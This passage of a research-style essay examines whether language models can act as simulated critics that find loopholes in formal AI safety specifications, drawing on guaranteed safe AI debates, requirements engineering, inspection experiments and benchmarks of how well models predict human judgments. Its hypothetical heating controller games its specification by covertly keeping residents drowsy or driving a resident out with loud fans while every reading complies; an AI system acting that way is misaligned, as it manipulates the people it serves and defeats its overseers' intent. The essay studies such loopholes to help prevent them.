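Supporters have a good reply on unfamiliar outcomes, which is that people can object to a new trick for an old reason. Nobody had written about a heating controller that drives a woman out of her bedroom, but many people have written about losing a night's sleep. The same is true of the cat in the oven. If models can apply old reasons to new tricks, it matters much less that little has been written about the tricks themselves.

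For some holes in a specification, a language model has fewer recorded human reactions to draw on. A heating controller might learn that residents doze when the lounge is slightly warm, and that dozing residents ask for less heat elsewhere. It could then keep the lounge warm to reduce their requests, with every reading between 18 and 24 °C and nobody noticing. People might object strongly to being managed this way if they knew, but they have left few records of reactions to influence they never detected. Russell expected "some bits and pieces left in the corners" that a machine would not understand or that people would disagree about. He thought a machine that had the basics right could still be shown to be not very harmful. But when a specification is heavily optimised, trouble is most likely in those corners.

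Simulated critics are also limited because, as Drexler stated in 2019, predicting whether people would approve of an event is a different task from predicting the event. A model of approval may judge intended consequences well without identifying unforeseen ones. If the description mentions bedrooms at −3 °C but no burst pipe, the critic has to work out that the cold could burst a pipe before it can predict the caretaker's objection.

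Drexler's position on wording and judging is nearly the opposite of his opponents'. *Role Architectures* argues that a model trained to predict text learns to model the human thought that produced it. It adds that such a model represents how many kinds of writers think, not how a specific person thinks in a particular situation. Both sides could test their views by describing the same cold bedroom in cheerful and in alarming language, then keeping the language fixed and changing the temperature. If a critic's predictions follow the tone and ignore the temperature, it is imitating. A critic with the reverse pattern is useful, regardless of what its internal process is called.

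The claim that false alarms waste only time holds only if reviewers recognize them as false. A fluent objection may persuade reviewers who would never have raised it themselves, and the specification then gains an unnecessary clause. Supporters can answer that engineers should show reviewers each outcome before the critic's reasons, and include outcomes the critic did not flag. *Item-Mean Surrogates* applies a similar standard to research on simulated participants, counting a model's answers as validated only if someone has compared them with human answers.

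The danger of a critic that raises no objection is easier to calculate. Suppose engineers think there is a 50 per cent chance that their specification contains a serious family of holes, and believe the critic would catch such a family 80 per cent of the time. If it raises no objection, they should lower their estimate to 17 per cent. But if the critic would really catch the family only 30 per cent of the time, the correct estimate is 41 per cent.

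It is mildly reassuring when even the weak critic finds nothing. The harm comes from overrating that result, and above all from cancelling a better check because of it. A residents' panel with a 60 per cent chance of catching the family would have brought the figure down to 29 per cent. Engineers who replace the panel with the weak critic believe the figure is 17 per cent when it is 41. If they use both, and the misses are independent, it falls to 22 per cent.

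Planting known holes in a specification gives some idea of the critic's real recall, but the measured figure will probably be too high because people tend to plant familiar holes that they can imagine. Davidad, a supporter, warns in a draft that reading a language model's output cannot substitute for understanding the formal statement, because the output is often untrue.

### The quarrel over guaranteed safe AI

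A parallel argument has run for several years over whether anyone can write adequate safety specifications at all. Critics of guaranteed safe AI distinguish between proving that software does what its owner wants and proving that it harms nothing else. The first requires describing the software's own behaviour, while the second requires knowing every way it could harm the rest of the world. For example, a program might send only ordinary requests to another company's database and still trigger an undiscovered fault there. Nobody can write a clause against that fault, and the critics expect biology and human society to be much harder than databases.

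Advocates reply that a specification can offer a narrower guarantee. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's example that you don't need to understand music to be confident that listeners' hearing is safe, as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. A 79-decibel hum all night would keep a whole care home awake, but the limit would still protect the residents' hearing, which is all it was meant to do. A narrower guarantee leaves less room for loopholes but protects nothing outside its scope. Kolly and Segerie think this may be acceptable for a few weeks but risky for decades if the system has great influence.

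The critics also complain that advocates of guaranteed safe AI cite well-understood domains such as electricity grids to show that it is feasible, but cite powerful general AI to show that it is important. Such an AI might manipulate people, and nobody has shown how to write a specification against exploiting human psychology. Some advocates partly agree. They do not propose the method for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and they hope instead for many separate guarantees in narrower domains. The heating controller is one of the feasible cases unless it affects the residents themselves, for example by making them drowsy.

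Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal account of what a system should be optimised for, so the difficulty is not unique to their approach. This is a fair point when choosing between approaches, but it does not improve a given specification. A better reply is that people can inspect a formal specification and argue about it, which they cannot do with preferences hidden in a trained model. But inspection works only if people can see what the formula allows.

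Davidad considered using people's informal judgment directly instead of a formula. He decided against it because that judgment is "buggy and inconsistent", and cited the law as an example of firmer lines reducing harm. Predictions of the same unreliable judgment can still be useful for testing the formula. If a night nurse and a manager disagree about an outcome during testing, the people writing the formula learn that they have a decision to make, whereas an optimiser could exploit the disagreement if informal judgment were the specification.

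Some critics object to the word "guarantee" in guaranteed safe AI, and better tools cannot settle that objection. Advocates plan to monitor systems after deployment and switch to a backup if the world model proves wrong. Critics approve of monitoring but ask why anyone would need it if the proof guaranteed safety. Some advocates answer that every safeguard has gaps and that guaranteed safe AI adds another layer. Critics reply that such a layer should not be called a guarantee. By then, the two sides may expect the same results from the same system and disagree only about what should count as success.

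### Finding holes and certifying their absence

A single example is enough to show that a specification has a hole, but certifying that it has none requires establishing something about every outcome in S. A simulated critic produces possible examples of holes. Supporters judge it by whether the specification is better than it would have been without the search, while opponents judge it by whether the specification is now good enough to rely on. A critic can improve a specification without making it good enough to rely on, and which standard to apply cannot be decided by experiment.

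Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and accept only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. At Level 4, an automated tool feeds inputs to a system and uses the responses to choose new ones. A search that generates more outcomes like those the critic has flagged is roughly a Level 4 check, applied to the specification instead of the system. Level 8 requires a formula for how much of the space of possibilities remains uncovered. Nobody can write that formula for the intent behind a specification, because the intent has no formal description. A controller could therefore be proven at Level 9 to meet a specification that has itself been checked only at about Level 4.

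Sampling offers something in between, at least in theory. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This supports only modest confidence, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of such a run. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. If people judged 3,000 randomly chosen outcomes and objected to none, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one outcome in 1,000 is a hole. If a critic with 80 per cent recall did the judging instead, the limit would rise to one in 800, and if the critic's recall were unknown, we could not set a limit.

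Even a sound limit of this kind matters little to the residents, because it applies to outcomes drawn at random, and an optimiser doesn't draw at random. A hole that makes up one millionth of S may be the cheapest way to comply, and if it is, the controller will choose it every night.

A statistician can use the overlap between two critics' findings to estimate how many kinds of hole remain, but the estimate will be too low if the critics share blind spots. Suppose one critic finds 60 kinds, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The usual estimate of the total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75. Together the critics have found 70, which suggests that five are left. This method assumes that the critics find holes independently and that every kind has a chance of being found. If there are another 30 kinds that neither critic can find, the lists and the estimate stay the same, but the true total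 is 105.

Certification becomes possible when the authors fix in advance which features an outcome can contain. Five yes-or-no features, such as whether a room is occupied and whether it is below 18 °C, give 32 combinations, and the residents could judge all of them in an hour or so. Twenty features give just over a million combinations, which would take one person about 35,000 hours. A simulated critic could judge them all, but this would produce a complete list of its predictions, not of the residents' opinions. In both cases the certificate covers only the chosen features, so if noise is left out, the certificate will not account for objections to noise from the fans.

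How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed hole would do. A home that tries a new controller in one wing, with staff on hand to turn it off, can reasonably settle for a search that finds most of the holes, because a miss would mean an uncomfortable night. Drexler had this setting in mind when he asked for small steps and limited stakes. Where the first failure could be irreversible, people can't rely on adding the missing clause afterwards.

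## The view from requirements engineering

Requirements engineering is the part of software and systems engineering that involves working out what a system should do and checking whether the written requirements match. Its practitioners looked for gaps in specifications long before language models existed. They ask a fixed set of questions about every rule and every assumption behind it, and they consult people who know different things about the system, rather than relying on any person or machine to notice a bad outcome unprompted.

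This practice suggests a third view of simulated critics. People find holes in a specification by asking structured questions and involving varied reviewers, and a model is useful to the extent that it carries out the structured questioning. A model that answered four hundred dull questions about a heating system would be useful even if it were mediocre at predicting what people would disapprove of.

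### Assumptions, machines and requirements

In 1997 the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published a framework for requirements. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled what a requirement is. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the central idea as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

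D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, a statement that people want to be true of the world. D is the set of domain assumptions, which describe how the world behaves whether or not anyone builds the machine. S is the specification, which describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world. The symbol ⊨ means that D and S together must imply R.

This S is narrower than the formal specification of the care home. The 18–24 °C rule is about rooms and residents, so in Zave and Jackson's terms it belongs to R. Their S would be the controller's routine, such as "when the motion sensor registers somebody, heat the room until the thermometer reads 18". D connects S to R through the assumptions that the sensor registers anyone in the room, the thermometer is accurate, and the boiler is strong enough. A verifier's world model serves as D.

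Even when the implication holds, the system can fail people in two ways. First, D can be false. For example, a motion sensor registers an empty room when a sleeping resident has hardly moved for half an hour. The heating goes off and the temperature falls below 18 °C with the resident still in bed, which breaks the rule even though the proof is valid. Second, D can be true but R can miss the intent, as when the fans drive the resident out and the rule stops applying.

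Zave and Jackson used "designations" to avoid confusing the room with the sensor. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from their paper, defines these as informal descriptions of what each basic formal term means in the world. For "occupied", the specification's writers would have to choose between "a person is in the room" and "the sensor has registered a person". If they never choose, they may prove a theorem about the sensor and mistake it for a guarantee to the resident. Choosing requires knowledge of sensors more than of logic. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research in the field, likewise finds that checking requirements depends heavily on understanding the constraints and risks of the setting.

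### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes conditions that the aircraft's control logic used as a proxy for being on the runway.

An A320 slows down with ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift), reverse thrust from the engines, and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reverse thrust would be dangerous in the air, so the control logic locked them until the aircraft met an "on ground" condition. The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear leg, enough to compress its shock absorber, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust needed the shock absorbers on both legs to be compressed. The pilots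 could not override the locks.

Earlier arrivals had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal. They banked the aircraft against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left wheels did not touch down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In those nine seconds the aircraft used up more than a quarter of the runway, and the crew tried the wheel brakes and full reverse thrust, but neither worked. The wheel brakes needed both sets of wheels to be spinning and took about four more seconds to start working.

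Engineers can fit this accident to Zave and Jackson's formula in two ways. Suppose R is "when the aircraft is on the runway and the pilots select reverse thrust, it operates". Then R was sensible, but D was false because it included the assumption that an aircraft on the runway rests on both main legs. Suppose instead that R is only "reverse thrust never operates in the air". Then the logic met R throughout the accident, and the fault was in R itself, which should also have protected the aircraft's ability to stop.

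The accident can't be blamed on bad requirements alone. The official report lists the crew's incorrect decisions as the cause, including landing in a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, and adds that design features and an inadequate manual also affected their actions. According to the University of Bielefeld, a later causal analysis identified fundamental factors that the report mentions but does not list as causes. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the flight manual's account of the brakes in a formal notation, which helped him identify ambiguities and omissions. This only required him to state what happens in every case, without predicting any human reaction.

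Given a description of the landing, such as "the aircraft rolled for nine seconds and the pilots could not use reverse thrust", almost any model would predict that a human critic would object. But if a world model assumes that both sets of wheels touch down together, no solver that works from it can generate that outcome, and the simulated critic never reads about it. Requirements engineers therefore put much of their effort into D.

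### Searching for obstacles

Obstacle analysis is a formal way to do this. It comes from van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, published in 2000. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if it passes two tests:

D, O ⊨ ¬G

D, O ⊭ false

The first test requires that the goal G fails whenever O occurs in a world that obeys D. The second requires that O is consistent with D, so that it could happen. G can be something people want or an assumption about a person or a device. In the care home, if D includes "the sensor registers anyone who is in the room" as a fixed fact, then a sleeper whom the sensor misses contradicts D, and the second test rules out a real danger. If the engineers treat the same sentence as a goal, they look for ways it could fail.

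They can do so in three steps:

1. Negate the goal: at some time the room is occupied and the sensor does not register it.
2. List the conditions that must hold for the sensor to register someone: the person moves, nothing blocks the sensor's view, and the sensor has power.
3. Negate each condition in turn. The obstacles are an occupied room where nobody moves, one where a wardrobe blocks the view, and one where the power has failed.

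The first of these happens every night. Engineers can repeat the last two steps to find more specific obstacles, or look up a ready-made pattern in a library that van Lamsweerde and Letier checked with a theorem prover.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also define a list of obstacles as complete if D guarantees the goal whenever none of the obstacles occurs. Their example, taken from an account of a real aircraft incident, is the assumption that an aircraft moving on the runway has its wheels turning. They list three obstacles: the wheels are not out, they are blocked, or they are aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). The list is complete only if D also states that the wheels turn when all three are ruled out. For nine seconds at Warsaw, the left wheels were out and free to turn but still in the air. An engineer who had accepted the extra statement would have had a valid proof that the list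 was complete, even though it omitted this case. Van Lamsweerde and Letier themselves stress that completeness is always relative to what people know about the domain.

Engineers have to look for the purpose behind the heating rule to find holes in the rule itself, rather than failures to meet it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier identify higher goals by asking *why* about a known goal, and lower ones by asking *how*. One reason to keep an occupied bedroom between 18 and 24 °C is so that a resident can sleep in her own room. For her to do that, the room must be warm enough, quiet enough and free of strong draughts. Negating "quiet enough" gives an obstacle, such as a fan running at full speed.

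Write F for the home's formal specification. The loud fan is a hole because it defeats the higher goal and is consistent with the specification as well as with the domain:

D, O ⊨ ¬G

D, F, O ⊭ false

A thermostat engineer might not list "quiet enough" as a condition, though a night nurse would. Van Lamsweerde and Letier expect such omissions and suggest drawing out the missing conditions gradually from clients and experts. A language model could be one more source. The engineers would ask it "what must be true for an 85-year-old to sleep in her own bedroom?", without asking whether anyone would object, and then check its answers one by one. The model could be useful here even if it misjudged how strongly people object.

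The method also offers repairs other than adding a clause. Engineers can give a job to someone else, for example by having a nurse at the door record whether a bedroom is occupied. They can change the surroundings. If staff drain the pipes in a closed wing, the cold can't burst them, so the specification needs no minimum temperature to protect them. Engineers can also accept that an obstacle will sometimes occur and limit the damage, for instance with an alarm that wakes the caretaker when the temperature falls to 3 °C. Or they can decide that the obstacle is too trivial to address.

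Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried the method on the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system, which had failed twice in the autumn of 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals, derived obstacles to each lowest-level goal and compared the obstacles with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that occurred and many others that could have. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they worked from the inquiry's report on those failures. An engineer in 1991 would have had to think of the same goals and domain facts without that report.

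### Guide words

Hazard analysts use simpler lists of questions. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" to every quantity in a design. For the care home, "no heat" leads to the closed wing and its frozen pipes, and "more fan speed" leads to the noisy bedroom. Van Lamsweerde and Letier compare their rules of thumb to these guide words. One rule is that engineers should consider whether a monitoring device's information might be missing, late or wrong.

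System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, starts from control actions. For each action, analysts ask what happens if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it should not, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it for too long. For example, heating that stops and restarts every few minutes can make the temperature in a lounge swing between 18 and 24 °C.

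Seven guide words and five quantities make a grid of 35 questions, and a blank cell shows that nobody has considered that combination. Asking a simulated critic an open question leaves no record of which combinations were missed. A language model could fill in the grid in seconds, and people could then spend their time on the answers. But the grid covers only the quantities that somebody chose to include.

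### What the inspection experiments found

Most reviews of requirements still depend on people reading documents, and researchers have tested whether a structured way of reading helps them. In a 1995 experiment, Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students in teams of three inspect two specifications, a 24-page one for a steam plant's water-level monitor and a 31-page one for a car's cruise control. The first contained 42 known faults and the second 26, all of which occurred naturally and were not planted. Some readers chose their own approach and some used a checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different written procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

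Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, they report that students with scenarios found 51 per cent of the known faults, compared with 35 per cent for the other students. The professionals found 38 per cent with scenarios and 21 per cent without, though these figures come from only six teams. The checklist, then the industry standard, did not help either group, and the professionals did worse with it than with no guidance.

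The result suggests that telling a model to "check for noise, cold, damp and anything else" may add little. A prompt would be closer to a scenario if it gave the model one class of hole and a procedure for finding it, such as "for each room, list every way the controller could cause it to be empty". The comparison is loose, because a narrow task may help people mainly by saving their attention, and limited attention may not be a problem for a model.

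After reading alone, each team met to combine its findings. The professionals' meetings found new faults amounting to 5.0 per cent of the known total but dropped 6.7 per cent that a member had already written down. The students' meetings gained 3.9 per cent and lost 7.2 per cent. Porter and Votta suggest that some reviewers forgot a correct finding or let colleagues talk them out of it. Engineers who use several personas therefore have reason to collect the answers separately and keep objections that only one persona raises. Dropping whatever appears in only one run of ten saves time but may lose correct findings, as those meetings did.

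Other researchers have had mixed success with the same idea. The table draws on *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000), which reviews earlier experiments. "Fault scenarios" are the procedures from the 1995 experiment, and "perspectives" are reading roles such as tester or user.

| Experiment | Method | Reviewers | Did it beat checklists or unguided reading? |
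|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | Fault scenarios | 48 students | Yes |
| Lucent | Fault scenarios | 18 professionals | Yes |
| Bari | Fault scenarios | 30, at a university | No |
| Strathclyde | Fault scenarios | 50, at a university | On one document of two |
| Linköping | Fault scenarios | 24, at a university | No |
| NASA | Perspectives | 25 professionals | Yes for combined lists; for individuals, only on general documents |
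| Kaiserslautern | Perspectives | 51, at a university | Yes |
| Maryland, 1998 | Perspectives | 66, at a university | Yes |

In the Bari experiment, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio reused the original materials and found no advantage for scenarios (*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*). They mention differences in culture and skills as a difficulty in reusing those materials. A later meta-analysis found that the effect size varied too much between the five scenario experiments to treat them as one result. It gave two possible explanations, that the American readers knew the notation better and that cruise control was more common in American cars. The second does not fit well with the Strathclyde results, where scenarios helped with the cruise control but not with the water monitor. If background knowledge does decide whether a procedure works, a language model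 with broad knowledge might benefit more from a procedure than a student does, but none of these experiments could show that.

The perspective experiments are closer to persona prompts. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues asked developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to read requirements as a tester, a developer or a user. The tester wrote a test for every requirement and asked, among other things, whether a similar test for another requirement would give a contradictory result. The developer drafted a design, and the user drafted a manual. The documents described a cash machine, a parking garage and two flight-dynamics systems, and each contained between 15 and 29 planted defects.

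The reviewers worked alone, and Basili and colleagues simulated teams by combining the defect lists of one reviewer reading as a tester, one as a developer and one as a user. The combined lists covered significantly more defects than those from NASA's usual technique. However, everyone used the usual technique first, because a reader who has learned a role can't easily forget it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

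Each role was meant to reveal different defects, and Regnell and colleagues tested directly whether it did. They assigned 30 students at Lund University to three roles, ten to each, and had them read the cash-machine and parking documents. Readers in the three roles did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how fast they found them or which ones they found. A simulation showed that 30 readers were enough to detect fairly small differences. In the Kaiserslautern experiment, too, readers in different roles did not differ significantly in their detection of five classes of defect.

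These results suggest that the benefit came from the work assigned with a role, not from the role itself. Readers did better when they had to write tests or a manual, and which of the two they wrote made little difference. A prompt that begins "you are an 85-year-old resident" assigns only the role. It could also assign the work by having the model write out the resident's evening hour by hour and check at each point whether she could do what she wanted. More detailed instructions do not always help. In a Trondheim experiment with 48 reviewers, those who received more detailed instructions for their roles took longer than those with the original instructions, reported fewer possible defects and did not detect significantly more real ones.

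These results don't show that real residents would add nothing. The students who read "as a user" were engineers imagining a user of a parking garage's control system, and a language model is in roughly the same position. Many of the defects were also contradictions or ambiguities that a careful reader can find in the text, but the text contains no sign of a missing rule about fan noise.

The best evidence for variety comes from an experiment that assigned no roles. In 1990 Martin and Tsai proposed N-fold inspection, in which several teams inspect the same document separately and a moderator merges their lists. In their trial, each team found less than half of the faults that the teams found combined, and the teams found largely different faults. This is compatible with the Lund result, because roles may make no difference on average even if individual readers find very different faults because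 of what they know and notice.

If each of nine teams had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding any given fault, together they would find 96 per cent of the faults. Real teams will find fewer, since some faults are hard for everybody and even independently written programs often fail on the same inputs. Nine personas of one model may do worse than real teams because they lack the teams' differences in experience. On this evidence, an engineer who wants to add critics should look first for different people, then for different models, and only then for different personas.

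### Detecting vacuous satisfaction

Engineers can detect one class of holes in a specification without a model of people. In the late 1990s, Beer and colleagues at IBM developed vacuity detection, which finds formulas that pass for a trivial reason when a hardware design is checked. They reported that typically about a fifth of the formulas passed this way in the first verification runs on a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment.

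Their method is to look for a part of the formula that makes no difference to the result. For the heating rule, an engineer replaces the temperature band with "false":

G(occupied → false)

The modified rule is true only if the room is never occupied. If the verifier can prove it, the original rule held only because the room was always empty, regardless of temperature. If the verifier cannot, it returns a history in which somebody enters, and the people who wrote the rule can read that history as an example of the rule at work.

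In the care home, the check would flag the closed wing, and an author who asked why might then think of the pipes. The check would also catch the mistranslated theorem about 3ˣ = 5, because the proof would still succeed with "false" as the conclusion. It would not flag the bedroom with the loud fan if the resident still uses the room by day. To catch that case, engineers could test each night separately and list every bedroom that stayed empty all night. The list would also include the bedroom of the resident who spent the night at her daughter's house, so somebody would have to find out which absences were harmless. The swinging temperature in the lounge would pass every version of the check, since the room is occupied and the rule applies to every reading.

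Checking a specification for vacuous satisfaction takes one more run of the verifier, which is little extra work, so it makes sense to do it before asking any critic, human or simulated. The check finds this kind of hole reliably because vacuous satisfaction has a formal definition, which noise, exhaustion and lost sleep lack until someone writes one.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of simulated critics, their opponents and requirements engineers disagree about five questions.

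1. **How accurately do models predict ordinary human judgments?** The case for simulated critics needs good predictions. Requirements engineers need them less, because they would mostly ask a model for facts and cases that people then check.
2. **Do the predictions hold for unfamiliar outcomes and minority objections?** Opponents expect accuracy to fall where holes are most common. Supporters expect old reasons to carry over to new tricks.
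3. **Would a perfect prediction of human reactions be enough?** If the fault is in D, as in one reading of the Warsaw landing, people may never see the outcome they would object to. They may also misjudge the outcomes they do see.
4. **Do models and specification authors miss the same things?** The value of a second reader depends on it, whether that reader is a person, another model or the same model with a new persona.
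5. **Have model critics found real flaws in specifications?** Engineers already use language models in requirements work, so there are results to examine as well as arguments.

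## How accurately do models predict ordinary human judgments?

If a language model can't predict how people react to a stolen parking space or a vaccination message, engineers have little reason to trust its predictions about a controller that drives a resident out of her bedroom. Since 2023, researchers have tested models on thousands of familiar judgments. The models are good at ranking situations by how much people mind them, but much worse at estimating how many people would mind, or how strongly.

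### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves out

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared the moral judgments of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with people's. The study used 464 short scenarios from five published psychology papers, ranging from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from an oncoming car. After seeing 16 other scenarios as examples, the model rated each one on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In the one set of scenarios that allowed a breakdown by sex and age, the correlation was above 0.93 for both sexes and all age groups.

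A correlation doesn't measure whether a model's ratings are as high as people's. On the critic's 0–10 scale, a model that gave every outcome half the score people gave it would correlate perfectly with them, but at a threshold of 5 it would flag only outcomes that people score at 10. Averages also hide strong objections from a few people, such as the two residents at the windy end of the building.

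A wide range of scenarios also raises the correlation, because it includes easy contrasts such as saving a life versus stealing a parking space. Candidate outcomes for one building differ less. If they varied only a third as much as the 464 scenarios and the model made errors of the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.95 to about 0.71.

Dillion and colleagues called their own result an anecdote. They suggested that moral scenarios may be easy for a model because judgments depend on a few visible features, such as a person who acts on purpose, some damage and a vulnerable victim. The care home case has damage from frozen pipes but no culprit. The model also diverged from people where two intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. *Large Language Models Do Not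 Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes the broader conclusion with an experiment on reworded scenarios.

### Seventy survey experiments

A rating describes the reaction to one situation, but authors choosing between two clauses also need to know how much the reaction would change if the situation changed. To measure this, survey experiments give randomly chosen groups of people different versions of a text and calculate the effect as the difference between the groups' average answers.

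The largest test of whether models can predict such effects began as a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, so they could not select flattering results afterwards.

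For each experiment, GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical respondent, the text that person would have read and the survey question. The team repeated this for a representative range of respondents and averaged the simulated answers to each version of the text. The difference between the averages was the predicted effect. In the working paper, which covered a slightly different set of 476 effects, the predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85. In the *Nature* version, the correlation was again strong, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people.

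GPT-4's training data might have included some of the results, so the team separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff. The correlations remained high for those studies, and also when the team used well-known open-weight models, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

The sizes of the predicted effects were less accurate. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, estimates that they were around twice the real ones. If a new message raised support for a policy by 3 percentage points, a typical prediction would be about 6. Doubling every effect leaves the correlation unchanged, so a model can rank messages well and still mislead anyone deciding whether the better one is worth its cost.

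GPT-4's predictions also correlated less strongly with the results of a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions side by side and together measured 606 effects. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, so these results seem hard for anyone to predict. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The night nurse and the manager at the care home could therefore write down their own guesses before seeing the critic's, and the engineers could average all of them.

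Models are worse at predicting effects that depend on a combination of circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Many complaints about buildings involve such interactions. For example, a room at 18 °C may be comfortable for a resident who is walking about but too cold for one who has been sitting still for hours.

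### Predicting how many people object

None of these tests required a model to state what share of people would give each answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built a benchmark for that task. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. The score compares a model's prediction with an equal split:

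S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

The score is 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)), where P is the real distribution of human answers, Q is the model's prediction and U gives every answer the same share. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of people who would have to switch answers to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 80 per cent of residents object to an outcome and 20 per cent do not, so the distance from an equal split is 0.30. A model that predicts 95 per cent will object is off by 0.15 and scores 50, and one that predicts 62 per cent is off by 0.18 and scores 40. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a negative score means the model did worse than an equal split.

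The formula is undefined when people are evenly split, because it divides by TVD(P, U), which is then zero. Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the average distance for the whole dataset instead.

SimBench tested 45 models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.55 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.46 with extra reasoning. SimBench scores correlated very closely (0.94) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam that tests general knowledge and reasoning.

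How accurately a model predicts human judgments depends on how it was trained as well as on what it knows. Most models that people use have gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to follow requests. Hu and colleagues found that tuning improves predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsens them on questions that divide people. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Tuning makes a model follow the prompt better, which helps it predict the answers of the group it was asked about, in the format requested. But tuning also makes its predictions less varied, so it overestimates the share of people who give the most common answer.

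When a model overstates the majority view, the error is smaller if the majority is large. If 90 per cent of residents object and the model predicts 98, it is wrong by 8 points. If 55 per cent object and it predicts 85, it is wrong by 30. A tuned model is therefore a reasonable critic for a collapsed ceiling, which nearly everyone would mind, but a poor one for a rule about opening windows at night, on which residents may be more evenly split. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that simulated survey respondents still make some answers look nearly universal.

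Reverting to an untuned model would not solve the problem, since the best one in SimBench, OLMo-2-32B, scored only 15.90. An easier improvement is to ask a tuned model to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". Hu and colleagues found that this consistently worked better than reading the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

### What more computing power improves

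The models in SimBench are old by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones should do better on many of its questions. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) measured how much scaling helps, using 85 models that differ only in size and amount of training. The models predicted answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments, and the later answers of people in a long-running American panel study.

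On all three tasks, the error fell steadily with computing power:

log(error) ≈ α + β log(compute)

Here β is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. This line accounted for 85 to 97 per cent of the variation. The controlled models had at most 12 billion parameters, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 larger or more capable open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They conclude that performance on most opinion and behaviour tasks will improve rapidly with scale, but more slowly for opinions that are rare in the training text.

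Larger models were no better than smaller ones at matching people's aversion to risk, even after extra training on human choices. A model that critiques specifications will often have to predict how people react to a risk, such as a one-in-fifty chance that the heating fails on a cold night. If it predicts that residents will find this one-fiftieth as bad as a certain failure, it will probably underestimate how much they object.

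The 35 models were also untuned, because tuning narrows the range of predicted answers. Their progress is good evidence that bigger models learn more about people, but weaker evidence that commercial assistants will reflect the full range of what people think.

### Simulated people are too much alike

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) compared three newer assistants, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Chiron, a model the team had trained on human data. Each model simulated the participants in experiments that were not in Chiron's training data. The team measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much people within a group vary.

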